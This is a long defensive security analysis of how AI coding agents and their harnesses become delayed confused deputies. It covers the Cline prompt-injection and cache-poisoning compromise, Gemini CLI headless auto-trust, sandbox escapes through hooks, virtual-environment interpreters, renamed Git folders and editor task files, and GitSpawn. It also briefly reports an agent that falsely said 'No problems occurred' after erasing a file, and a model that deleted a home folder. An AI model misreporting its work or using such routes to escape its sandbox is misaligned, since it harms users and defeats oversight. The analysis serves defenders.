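The test is hard to apply to coding agents because their purpose is to write files that people will run. When the developer runs the repaired date parser from an ordinary terminal, the agent's code executes with the developer's authority, and the terminal doesn't check who wrote it. Read literally, the four conditions would cover most of the agent's useful work. But the developer asked for this change and chose to run the result. That decision can supply the missing check, and it plays the same role as the endorsements that Rajani and colleagues needed in their definition. The code may still be harmful, but the developer knowingly ran it with their own authority.

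Such a decision covers only what the developer knows will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent runs an ordinary build command that, several calls down, starts a script that leaks and corrupts the user's private key. Even with a permission prompt, the user cannot judge what the command will do, and afterward has no record of the damage. The agent's own account cannot replace that record because it may be wrong. The paper cites an agent that reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

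The same difficulty arises when a person types the build command. Someone who reads the agent's script before running it has taken its origin into account. The Alder developer had not, because they ran a familiar build without knowing that the agent had changed one of its steps. Many real cases lie between these two. For example, a developer may have seen the build script in a list of changed files without opening it, and the test gives no clear answer in such cases.

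A harness can also read a hostile file that the agent never touched. Manifold Security disclosed a set of such flaws, called GitSpawn, in September 2026. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* explains that a downloaded project's own Git settings caused coding agents to run a program at startup. The weaker party is whoever prepared the project, since that person has no rights on the developer's computer. All four conditions hold, so this is a delayed confused deputy, but restricting what the agent may write would not prevent it because the agent did not write the file. Estimates of how much risk agents add by writing files should therefore exclude such cases.

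Some accidents involve no deputy, even when the damage looks similar. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, described a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In his statement, quoted by Willison, he said this happened most often when Codex had full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. The agent already had the authority to delete those files and did so directly, so no stronger program had to read anything later. A working sandbox that protected the home folder would have blocked these deletions.

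## Poisoned build pipelines

Build systems had delayed confused deputies before coding agents existed. Open-source projects accept proposed changes from strangers, and a continuous-integration runner automatically builds and tests each one so that maintainers know whether it breaks anything before they read it. If the runner also holds the project's publishing credentials, a stranger with no rights over the project is supplying files to a machine that can publish it.

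Security specialists call this kind of attack *poisoned pipeline execution*. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists it as CICD-SEC-4 among the ten main risks to build and release pipelines. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* defines it as an attack in which someone who can reach a project's source code, but not its build environment, uses that access to make the build environment run malicious commands.

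The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* reproduces MITRE ATT&CK's entry, which distinguishes several forms of the attack. In the direct form, the attacker edits the pipeline's own settings file. In the indirect form, the attacker edits something those settings refer to, such as a build script or a unit test. A public form covers attackers who have no direct access to the project. The Alder agent's faulty cleanup step resembles the indirect form, though it wasn't malicious. Locking the settings file would not have prevented it, because the agent changed a script that the build was already going to run.

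### GitHub's two pull-request triggers

GitHub Actions is a service that runs pipelines for projects hosted on GitHub. A project defines *workflows*, which are lists of jobs that start when a specified event occurs. An outsider who wants to contribute usually copies the project into a *fork*, edits the copy and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the edits into the original.

GitHub's ordinary event for pull requests, pull_request, runs the workflow as written in the proposed change, so an outsider controls even the list of steps. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the job therefore gets a read-only access token and none of the project's other secrets. Some routine work, such as labeling pull requests, needs more access, so GitHub also offers a privileged event, pull_request_target, which provides the project's secrets and a token with write access. It takes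 the workflow from the project's main branch, so by default none of the outsider's code runs.

Both designs are sound, because one gives untrusted code little authority and the other gives a lot of authority to code the maintainers wrote. The privileged workflow becomes unsafe when maintainers make it fetch and build the outsider's files, often because their tests need a password. Fetching the files doesn't execute anything, but building or testing them runs the outsider's code with the project's credentials. Even a workflow that uses no secrets is exposed. GitHub Security Lab, the company's research team, points out that the job's token remains in memory, where any program running in the job may be able to get it.

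In 2021, GitHub Security Lab advised splitting the work between two workflows. The first builds the proposed change without secrets, saves its results and ends. The second then starts with the project's secrets and does only what requires them, such as posting the test results as a comment. The lab also describes running the privileged workflow only after a maintainer has labeled the pull request as safe. It recommends this only as a stopgap because it leaves a race between check and use, in which the outsider may push new changes after the maintainer adds the label and before the job starts.

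Many projects did not follow the advice. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in December 2024 attackers used a misconfigured privileged trigger to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, an AI software package. Trent's *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a larger case that began in February 2026 with Trivy, a security scanner. Attackers stole a powerful token through the same kind of misconfiguration, and the project did not fully replace its credentials. In March the attackers replaced the code behind most version labels of two Trivy components, and other projects' pipelines then ran the new code. Researchers estimated that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. As described, neither attack depended on an AI agent.

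GitHub has since moved from advice to restrictions. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard file-fetching component that refuses the most common unsafe pattern. Maintainers can turn this check off, and it does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means. In November, GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public projects would lose the privileged trigger from December 2 unless a policy explicitly allowed it. Private projects keep the trigger. GitHub had originally planned to enforce the change a month earlier.

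### What caches and artifacts carry between jobs

Dividing the work protects the project only if the privileged job treats what it receives as data. An *artifact* is a file that one job saves for another job or a person. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe for a privileged job to read a pull request's number or the text of a test report from an artifact. If the privileged job ran a program that the first job had built from an outsider's code, that would be a vulnerability, even though the privileged job never handled the source code. This agrees with Biba's result that data does not gain integrity by passing through a series of programs.

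A *cache* keeps files such as downloaded libraries so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Caches are easier to overlook than artifacts because nobody has to decide to pass files from one job to another. A job looks up an entry by its key and restores whatever is stored there. Maintainers often derive the key from the project's list of required libraries, so a matching key shows only that the list has not changed, not who stored the files or whether they are the listed libraries. In *cache poisoning*, as GitHub defines it, an attacker puts malicious content into the cache from an unprivileged workflow, and a privileged workflow may then execute it.

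In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), the security researcher Adnan Khan advised projects never to run untrusted code in the context of the main branch if any other workflow used caching. Khan poisoned the cache of Angular, a widely used web framework, and showed that this could give an attacker access to the deployment keys for its website. Khan also warned that a compromised library could spread from a tightly restricted workflow to others in the same project.

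For two years after that, the service still let every kind of workflow write to the cache, including those that strangers could start. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced on 26 June that a workflow now gets read-only access if someone other than a collaborator can trigger it and it shares the main branch's cache. It can still restore files that trusted workflows saved. Maintainers can override the restriction, but GitHub warns that doing so brings the risk back.

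### The Cline compromise

The change came four months after an incident at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent for editors and the command line. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude Code read and responded to each new issue (a bug report or request). According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could give the agent instructions by writing them in the title.

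The triage job could read the project and write to issues, but it held no publishing credentials. However, it ran on the main branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly job that published a preview version. The nightly job had credentials for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that these credentials could also publish ordinary releases. The marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used a single npm package for both kinds of release.

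Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several other ways of reaching the company, but received no substantive reply. Khan had tested the injection on a copy of the project, and the agent followed the planted instruction in every attempt. After Khan published the findings on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also removed caching from its publishing jobs and began replacing credentials. Cline later called its delay in responding "unacceptable".

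The replacement failed for npm because someone at Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The company checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that view did not include the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

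At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package. It matched the previous release except for an added step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the correct token. The unauthorized version had been live for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

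GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the incident low severity. Likhith was more alarmed, because OpenClaw can run as a permanent background service with broad access to the machine. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the altered package did not install or start that service, and thought the attack looked more like a prank. The low rating reflects the harm that occurred, but the token used to publish the altered package could also have been used to publish malware under Cline's name.

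Likhith found that Cline had published earlier releases through a stronger method, *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts a package from an identified pipeline that uses short-lived credentials. Those releases had provenance, a record of the source and build that produced them, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Partly for that reason, StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. npm still accepted it because, as far as Plate could tell from the package data, Cline had never disabled publishing by token.

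### Confirmed and inferred links in the attack

Accounts disagree on how the attacker stole the token. The Hacker News (2026) described Khan's route through the cache and reported that the attacker had used exactly that route. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Khan thought the triage workflow was the most obvious way in but could not be sure, and Cline's explanation of the cache route describes only what an attacker could have done.

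The most detailed investigation is Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which draws on a public archive of GitHub activity. The table below lists the evidence for each link separately.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sent the triage agent a hostile issue | Bargury recovered the deleted issue, dated 28 January | Confirmed by a public archive |
| The agent followed it and ran the stranger's code | Khan got this result on a copy of the project | Inferred for the real project |
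| Someone poisoned the cache | Release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way Khan recognized from his own testing tool | Inferred from strong evidence |
| The attacker took the npm token from the release job | Cline acknowledges that the token was exposed | Exposure confirmed, route inferred |
| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline and the package data | Confirmed |
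| The person who opened the issue also published the package | Timing and similar methods | Inferred |

The popular explanation that the attacker learned the method from Khan's 9 February disclosure is unlikely, because the hostile issue and the failed release jobs both came earlier. Bargury suggests that the attacker found it in Khan's test copy of the project, which Khan confirmed had been public. The vulnerable workflow was gone by 17 February. If the attacker stole the token through that workflow, they had held it for at least eight days before using it. Snyk's summary, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, treats the theft of the token and its later use in publishing as one event.

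Bargury attributes the whole attack with high confidence to the account that opened the issue, which is more than the evidence supports. Bargury completed the investigation in about two days with an AI tool's help, and the report is inconsistent about whether the script behind the hostile issue was recovered. The view that the attacker was a researcher seeking rewards rests mainly on the account's tests of another company's project and on the harmless package.

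The accounts also differ on a smaller point, the cache. Willison (2026) wrote that the triage and release workflows used the same cache key. According to Khan and Cline, a workflow could reach the shared cache even if nothing in it mentioned caching, so a maintainer who read only the triage workflow would have seen no connection to the release job.

### The release job as a delayed confused deputy

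The nightly release job met all four conditions for a delayed confused deputy. Code running in the triage job could write to the cache, and the release job, which had the publishing credentials, later restored files from it. The restored files could then run, because the build runs the libraries it depends on. The release job selected cache entries by key and did not check which workflow had stored them.

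If Khan's route is correct, the case involved two kinds of confused deputy. The triage agent treated an issue title as an instruction and immediately used its own access to run commands for a stranger. The release job was an ordinary program that did not interpret natural language, but hours or days later it used stored files that had been poisoned. A perfect filter for prompt injection would have protected the agent, but it would not protect a release job if someone poisoned its cache through a compromised library instead.

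The attacker used a valid token directly for the 17 February publication, and the registry did what that token authorized, so this step was not a confused-deputy attack. Repairing the pipeline did not end the incident because the deputy had already leaked the token, and the attacker could use it without the deputy.

On 9 February, Cline eliminated two of the conditions by removing the triage workflow, which had given strangers one way to write to the cache, and stopping its publishing jobs from reading the cache. Khan had recommended that no job with publishing credentials read from a cache, arguing that the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes. Khan also advised limiting a triage agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Under the criteria GitHub announced in June, a triage job like Cline's would now get read-only access to the cache by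 default.

### Automatic trust in Gemini CLI

A harness can also become the deputy when it runs inside a pipeline. Google's Gemini CLI reads settings from the project it works on. On a developer's machine, it does so only if the folder passes a trust check, but in *headless* (unattended) mode nobody is there to answer the trust prompt. According to the advisory text in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, earlier versions automatically trusted the folder in headless runs and loaded its configuration and environment variables.

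A stranger's pull request could therefore supply settings that the harness accepted as the maintainers' own. Novee Security, one of the finders, explained in a report quoted by The Hacker News that these settings caused commands to run on the host before the agent's sandbox had started. The attacker did not have to mislead the model, and the sandbox could not stop the commands. As with the GitSpawn flaws, the less privileged party was the person who prepared the files, and the agent wrote nothing.

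The advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, also covers a weakness in how Gemini CLI restricted the tools an agent may use. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April 2026 and gives the flaw a score of 10.0, the maximum, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-12537 in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under CVSS version 4.0 but only 7.8 under version 3. GitHub's score is for an attacker who works over a network and needs neither privileges nor any action by a user. Those conditions fit a public pipeline that automatically processes strangers' pull requests, but not every use of the tool. Google said the impact was limited to headless runs.

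The fixes are in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3, and in run-gemini-cli 0.1.22, which runs Gemini CLI in GitHub Actions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of 24 June, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026).

The update changes how unattended runs handle trust, and Google warned that some existing pipelines would need manual review. Maintainers now have to decide whether to trust the folder. To decide well, they need to know who can change its contents, which in a public project may be anyone who opens a pull request.

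### What carries over to a developer's machine

GitHub Security Lab also advised developers not to build an untrusted pull request on their own machines without carefully examining the code. An agent's changes need the same care. A developer can let the agent build and test inside the sandbox, and keep credentials for publishing out of any environment that runs the agent's unreviewed changes.

Suppose the Alder agent installs a library in the workspace while repairing the date parser. The developer's next build, run from an ordinary terminal, loads that copy with the developer's full authority. Reviewing the agent's source code edits would not reveal a problem in the library, just as reviewing Cline's source would not have revealed a poisoned cache. For an important build, the developer can start from a clean copy of the project and fetch the libraries again.

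GitHub's restrictions are harder to reproduce on Alder's laptop. GitHub can check which event started each job and whether a stranger could have caused it, then issue a weaker token before the job begins. On the laptop, a file's ordinary permissions don't record whether the editor, a hook or the agent wrote it. The laptop also has no single moment at which to apply a rule, because the editor reads project files all day and may start a program in response to any of them.

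GitHub also advises running privileged jobs on isolated machines that are not reused. The developer's laptop has to be reused for years, and it holds personal files and passwords. Even if the agent worked on a disposable machine, its edits would have to return to the laptop to be useful. Cline could stop its release job from reading the cache if it accepted slower builds, but a developer has to read the workspace because it contains the work they asked for.

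Unlike on a laptop, nobody is present in a pipeline to approve an action. But pull requests let maintainers review a change before it joins the main branch. In a local workspace, the agent's edit is already in place when the developer first sees it, and the editor may already have acted on it.

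## Project files that editors and Git run outside the sandbox

Editors, harnesses and Git start programs, often in the background, based on files they find in a project folder. These files are in effect part of a program because they determine which program runs, even though they look like settings or supporting data.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users define hooks in an ordinary settings file. An editor *task* is a saved command, such as one that runs the project's tests. Many Python projects contain a *virtual environment*, a folder with its own libraries and *interpreter*, the program that runs Python code. Git settings can name helper programs, including one that lists changed files so that Git doesn't have to search a large project for them.

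In the cases below, files of all four kinds took effect with the full authority of the developer's account, outside the agent's sandbox.

| File in the project | What reads it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hook definition | The harness's hook runner | At a set event, such as the end of the agent's turn |
| Editor task | The editor's task runner | When the developer starts it or, if the editor allows this, when the folder opens |
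| Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension | When the editor opens or reloads the folder, or notices a new environment |
| Git settings that name a helper | Git, started by the editor or the harness | When either asks Git about the state of the project |

Teams keep such files in the project so that everyone builds and tests it the same way. Cohen and colleagues point out that teams assumed people would write these files and other people would review them. Coding agents also write files, and a sandbox that permits writes to the workspace may let them edit a task definition like any other text file.

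### Pillar's seven findings

Pillar Security, where Cohen and colleagues work, published the series *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* on 20 July 2026. The series describes seven ways around the restrictions on agents in four products: Codex, Gemini CLI and two AI code editors, Cursor and Google's Antigravity.

The series groups the findings into four failure modes. Some sandboxes block only a list of known dangers, which is never complete. Some products let the agent write project settings that other components execute. Some approve a command because its name seems safe, without checking its arguments. Some let the agent reach a daemon that can do things the agent cannot.

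| Finding | Product | Failure mode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the macOS sandbox rules | Antigravity | Incomplete list of dangers | No patch as of July 2026 |
| Access to Docker's daemon | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Privileged daemon | Fixed |
| Project interpreter | Cursor | Executable project files | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git metadata | Cursor | Executable project files | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
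| Git command that appeared read-only | Codex | Approval by command name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Hook compatibility | Cursor | Executable project files | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Editor task file | Antigravity | Executable project files | No patch as of July 2026 |

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google considered both Antigravity findings hard to exploit and did not patch them.

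Pillar sells software that protects and monitors individual computers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it describes. The vendors' fixes and the public advisories for several of the flaws are better evidence that the flaws existed than Pillar's description of their importance.

For the hook, the interpreter and the task file, the researchers typed the instructions to the agent themselves. They argue that the same instructions could arrive in a document that the agent reads, which is plausible. The demonstrations show what happens after an agent writes the file, but they do not measure how often an agent would follow a hidden instruction to write it.

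### A hook in another product's format

Cursor could load hooks written in Claude Code's format. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor accepted them from a settings file that its own sandboxed agent could write. When the agent's turn ended, Cursor's hook runner ran the hook's command as the developer, without asking for approval. If the agent had tried to run the same command itself, the sandbox and approval rules would have applied.

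Cohen attributes the flaw to how developers think about compatibility features. A team adds support for another product's settings and assumes this is harmless, while writing its security rules mainly for its own product's settings folder. But a command does the same thing whichever product's format defines it. Cohen says the error is treating hook settings as project state rather than as instructions to execute.

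According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), the flaw affected versions of Cursor's desktop editor before 3.0.0. GitHub rated its severity 8.5 out of 10 under CVSS version 4.0, while NVD published no score of its own. The entry lists sandbox escape, access to local data and persistence across turns as possible results.

All four conditions for a delayed confused deputy hold here, although the delay may be only moments. A developer who waits for the agent to finish before reading its changes would see the hook only after it had run. According to the record, the file could come from either the agent or a malicious workspace, so the weaker party could be the agent or whoever supplied the project.

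According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex now requires users to review and approve hooks before it runs them. The group then looked for other ways a trusted project could start a program, and found one in Codex and another in Claude Code. Neither involved a hook, a response from the model or approval of a shell command. Attackers already use hooks for persistence. The security company Tenable reports that a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud adds hooks to coding agents' settings in developers' home folders so that it runs in later sessions.

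### The interpreter inside the project

A list of dangerous settings files can easily omit a project's interpreter, because an interpreter isn't a setting. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Cursor includes Microsoft's Python extension, which searches a project for virtual environments and runs each interpreter it finds to learn its version and location. The extension runs in a part of the editor outside Cursor's sandbox.

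The sandboxed agent could replace the interpreter with another program. The sandbox limited what that program could do if the agent ran it, but if the extension ran it, the program had the developer's full authority. Checking either component alone would have found nothing wrong, because the extension was working normally and the agent had stayed inside the workspace.

The extension recognizes a virtual environment by the files it contains, whatever the folder's name, so blocking the usual folder names would not have solved the problem. Lisichkin confirmed this with replacement interpreters that recorded which process had started them. In two folders with names unrelated to Python, that process was the unsandboxed part of Cursor.

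Blocking every change to a virtual environment would be more effective but would interfere with ordinary work, because installing a library for a project usually changes the project's environment. Lisichkin instead suggests turning off the automatic search or protecting the files that make a folder a virtual environment.

NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 7.7 and lists it as affecting only Cursor on macOS when the agent runs in Auto-Run Sandbox mode. Cursor fixed it in version 3.1.2, so anyone who had installed 3.0.0 to fix the hook flaw needed another update. The record appeared on 11 August, three weeks after Pillar's post.

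### A protected name and an unprotected repository

Git keeps a project's history and settings in a folder normally called .git. Because those settings can make Git run programs, Cursor's macOS sandbox blocked the agent from writing to the settings file in that folder. The rule identified the file by its usual path.

However, Git also lets a project keep its metadata in a folder with a different name. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) found that the rule did not cover settings stored that way. Cursor's Git extension looks for new repositories automatically, so it found one that the agent had created and ran Git to check its state. Git read the settings and started the helper they named, outside the sandbox. The developer did not have to approve or open anything. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

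Cohen summarizes the mistake as "protecting a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". The sandbox used a text pattern to identify repositories, while Git uses its own rules, which do not depend on the folder's name. Both methods gave the same result for most projects, so ordinary use would not have revealed the difference.

A rule about a file name protects a resource only if every program that uses the resource relies on the same name. Identifying the exact file behind a path isn't enough either, because the sandbox could have done that for every file the agent wrote and still not detected that Git would later read settings from one of them. To protect Git's settings, the sandbox has to account for everything Git will accept as settings.

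In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) identifies the same gap in many attacks on coding agents. A check approves a name, such as a path or a command, and a later step connects that name to an object with a different effect. The Python extension is another example, because a rule about folder names would not match how the extension finds environments.

Project files can also affect whether a harness treats a folder as trusted. Git lets a developer keep several working copies of one repository, connected by files that point to the shared metadata. Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used such a file, without checking it, to decide whether the user had already trusted a folder. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), a hostile project could therefore be treated as one the user had approved, and its hooks would run without the trust prompt. The attacker had to know or guess the location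 of a trusted folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

On Windows, Cursor could run a malicious program from the project folder instead of the real Git if the program had the right file name. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* notes that the problem did not affect macOS or Linux and recommends the workspace-trust feature to customers who handle hostile repositories. In an August 2026 update, Cursor added that the editor itself now locates Git and checks the program's full path before running it.

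Commey tested several defenses against 74 attacks, including reconstructions of ten published incidents. A list of permitted tools failed to stop 66 of them, and adding the kind of command sandbox that current agents use reduced that number to 56. Commey selected the attacks while building a competing system, so these figures do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The flaws in Commey's own system may be more telling. Commey found eight during development, and seven were further gaps between a name and an object, even though Commey already knew about that problem.

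### Antigravity's task file

Antigravity's file tools already kept the agent's writes within the workspace and used a list of names to block changes to Git's folder and several files in the editor's settings folder. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, found that the list omitted the file that defines editor tasks.

Antigravity is built on Visual Studio Code and inherited its ability to run tasks when a folder opens. A task that the agent had defined could therefore run when the user reopened the project. The editor's task runner started it with the user's authority, outside the restrictions of Antigravity's Secure Mode. The task could run long after the agent's session had ended, so stopping the agent would not have removed the danger.

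Adding the missing name would close this gap, but Lisichkin doubts that it would be enough. The maintainer of such a list must know every file that some component might execute, and a new release or extension can add more. A list of permitted files would be safer because it would exclude forgotten names automatically, though it would also block some legitimate work. Both kinds of list control only what the agent writes. Lisichkin would prefer the editor not to run agent-written settings automatically, which would require it to track where settings came from.

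### GitSpawn

In Pillar's four workspace-file findings, the agent could write the file that a more privileged component later used. The GitSpawn flaws, which Manifold Security disclosed on 1 September 2026, involve files that were in the project before the agent started. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight findings in seven command-line agents. Manifold said it had also seen the pattern in other agents, which it did not name.

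A coding harness usually gives the model the project's current version and a list of changed files. To get this information, it runs Git in the background, sometimes as soon as the user starts the harness. The affected harnesses ran Git without disabling the project's Git settings. If those settings named a hostile helper program, Git ran it with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without asking for approval. In some products this happened before the user had accepted the workspace-trust prompt or even signed in.

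An ordinary clone, the usual way to download a Git repository, does not copy the original's local settings. The attack therefore requires the project to arrive as files with its metadata folder intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. This limits the risk, but some developers regularly receive projects that way. *GitSpawn* (Digital Matters, 2026) gives the example of web agencies, which often take over a client's old site as a folder because the client never had a repository to clone.

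Here the harness is the confused deputy, but the agent need not have written the project files. Commey's threat model makes a similar distinction by excluding existing files that developer tools execute regardless of what the agent does. The language model may not yet have received any text, so a prompt injection filter would have nothing to examine.

The workspace-trust prompt is meant for supplied files like these, but it works only if the harness waits for an answer before doing anything the project can influence. Suppose someone sends the Alder developer a project in an archive. If Alder calls Git to prepare its opening screen and only then asks whether to trust the folder, the developer's refusal comes too late to keep the project from influencing that call.

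### Patch status and OpenAI's records

Manifold retested the agents on 1 September. Four of the eight findings had no fix then.

| Agent | Versions known to be affected | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex | Command line 0.102.0 to 0.130.0; earlier desktop builds | Fixed in command line 0.131.0, macOS app 26.519.22136 and Windows app 26.519.21041 |
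| Cursor | Not stated | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | 2.1.193 | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, a separate path | 2.1.252 | Not fixed |
| Hermes Agent | 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 | Not fixed |
| Qwen Code | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Not fixed |
| Grok Build | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Not fixed |

A few days later, the developer who writes as paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 with a harmless helper in an untrusted project. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that the helper ran when paddo called Git directly but not when Claude Code started in its non-interactive mode. This supports the claim that Anthropic had fixed the startup flaw, but paddo did not test the separate path. On 28 September, Digital Matters advised users to install Claude Code 2.1.265 or later and still described one path as unresolved.

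Other groups found these problems too. Vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, which paddo takes as a sign that other researchers had discovered the same flaws independently. OpenAI credited three unrelated groups when it published three records of its own on 1 September.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of the flaw in Codex's command-line and desktop versions. The flaw, which has a severity score of 7.3, involves the Git helper that looks for changed files. CVE-2026-19593 affects only the desktop versions, which inspected a project when the user opened it. There, a different group of Git settings, used for processing file contents, could start the hostile program. A third record, CVE-2026-19590, covers the setting that specifies where Git finds its hooks.

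CVE-2026-19593 has a score of 9.8 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) shows that this score was calculated for an attack over a network that requires no action by the user. But according to OpenAI's description of the flaw, the user must open a project the attacker prepared, with its Git settings intact. CVE-2026-19592 requires much the same, but its lower score of 7.3 takes the user's action into account. The difference between the scores is therefore a poor guide to which flaw is more dangerous. Neither was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

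### Earlier fixes for the same problem

Code editors had this problem before coding agents did. Microsoft fixed it in Visual Studio Code 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) by not calling Git until the user trusted the folder. JetBrains fixed it in version 2021.3.1 of its editors (CVE-2022-24346). In March 2022, the researcher Justin Steven described how Git's file-change helper could be abused and listed programs that called Git when a user opened a folder. According to paddo, the list included several editors and the command-line prompts that display the current branch name.

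Claude Code later needed a similar series of fixes. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found that it ran Git before showing its trust prompt. Version 2.0.34 stopped running the Git command responsible, but version 2.0.50 still ran several others before the prompt, and Nizry found that a hostile project could exploit one of them. Claude Code also loaded some project settings, including hooks, too early. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. Manifold then found the startup flaw again in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026.

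paddo suggests a reason for the repeated failures. Visual Studio Code withheld Git until the user trusted the folder, so the same rule applied to every Git setting. Claude Code's later fix instead removed dangerous settings at each place where the harness called Git. Programmers then had to remember the protection whenever they added a feature, and they had to know which settings were dangerous. The separate path that Manifold reported was in a review feature that Anthropic added after the fixes Nizry described.

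Cursor's command-line agent had a comparable problem with its own settings. One feature gives the agent a separate working copy so that it does not disturb the developer's files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor prepared this copy by running a setup command from a file in the repository before asking whether the user trusted the project. Cursor had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-64109, in 2025, five months before releasing the feature.

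Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt in a build released on 23 July 2026, three days after Manifold reported the problem. When Manifold published its findings in August, it said the command still ran outside the sandbox in the builds then available. Unlike the Git settings in GitSpawn, this file came with an ordinary clone, so refusing projects sent as archives would not have protected a developer from it.

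## Settings, instructions and memory that a later session trusts

Project files can also change how the next agent session behaves. Suppose the Alder developer closes the editor after the agent repairs the date parser, and starts a new session the next morning. Alder rebuilds the session from saved files, some of which the agent could write.

### What Alder loads at the start of a session

Alder first reads its permission rules from the project settings and the standing approvals in the developer's home folder. It then reads a list of tool servers and starts each one. Next it builds the context from the memory file and the project's instruction file, which many real products call AGENTS.md. If the developer resumes an earlier conversation, the context may also include a summary of it.

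Some of this state sets policy because Alder's own code enforces it. If the settings pre-approve a command, Alder runs it without asking. The rest only influences the model. A sentence in the instruction file may encourage the model to use the network, but it can't make the sandbox allow access.

| Saved state | What uses it | Effect of a harmful change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings and standing approvals | The harness | Removes a check or widens access | Policy |
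| Tool-server list | The harness | Starts another program, often outside the sandbox | Policy |
| Instruction file | The model | Makes a harmful action more likely | Persuasion |
| Memory | The model | Makes a harmful action more likely, perhaps in many sessions | Persuasion |
| Summary of earlier work | The model and, in some designs, the permission check | Gives a false account of what the user wanted | Persuasion, or policy if a permission check reads it |

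A tool-server list has a second effect, because the descriptions of a new server's tools also enter the context.

A firm rule works well for policy state, such as an agent's permissions. An agent repairing a date parser doesn't need to change its own permissions, so Alder could make the files that store them read-only for the agent with little disruption to its work. A filter for malicious text would be less useful, because a setting that turns off approvals contains no instruction to a model, and a developer might legitimately choose it.

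The same rule would defeat the purpose of memory, since the agent has to add to it. A false note about the project can look exactly like a true one. Alder therefore needs limits that still apply when the model relies on false information, such as a sandbox and approvals that don't depend on the model's judgment. Policy state defines those limits, so an agent that can rewrite it can remove the main protection against bad instructions and memories.

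### Settings that remove the agent's own limits

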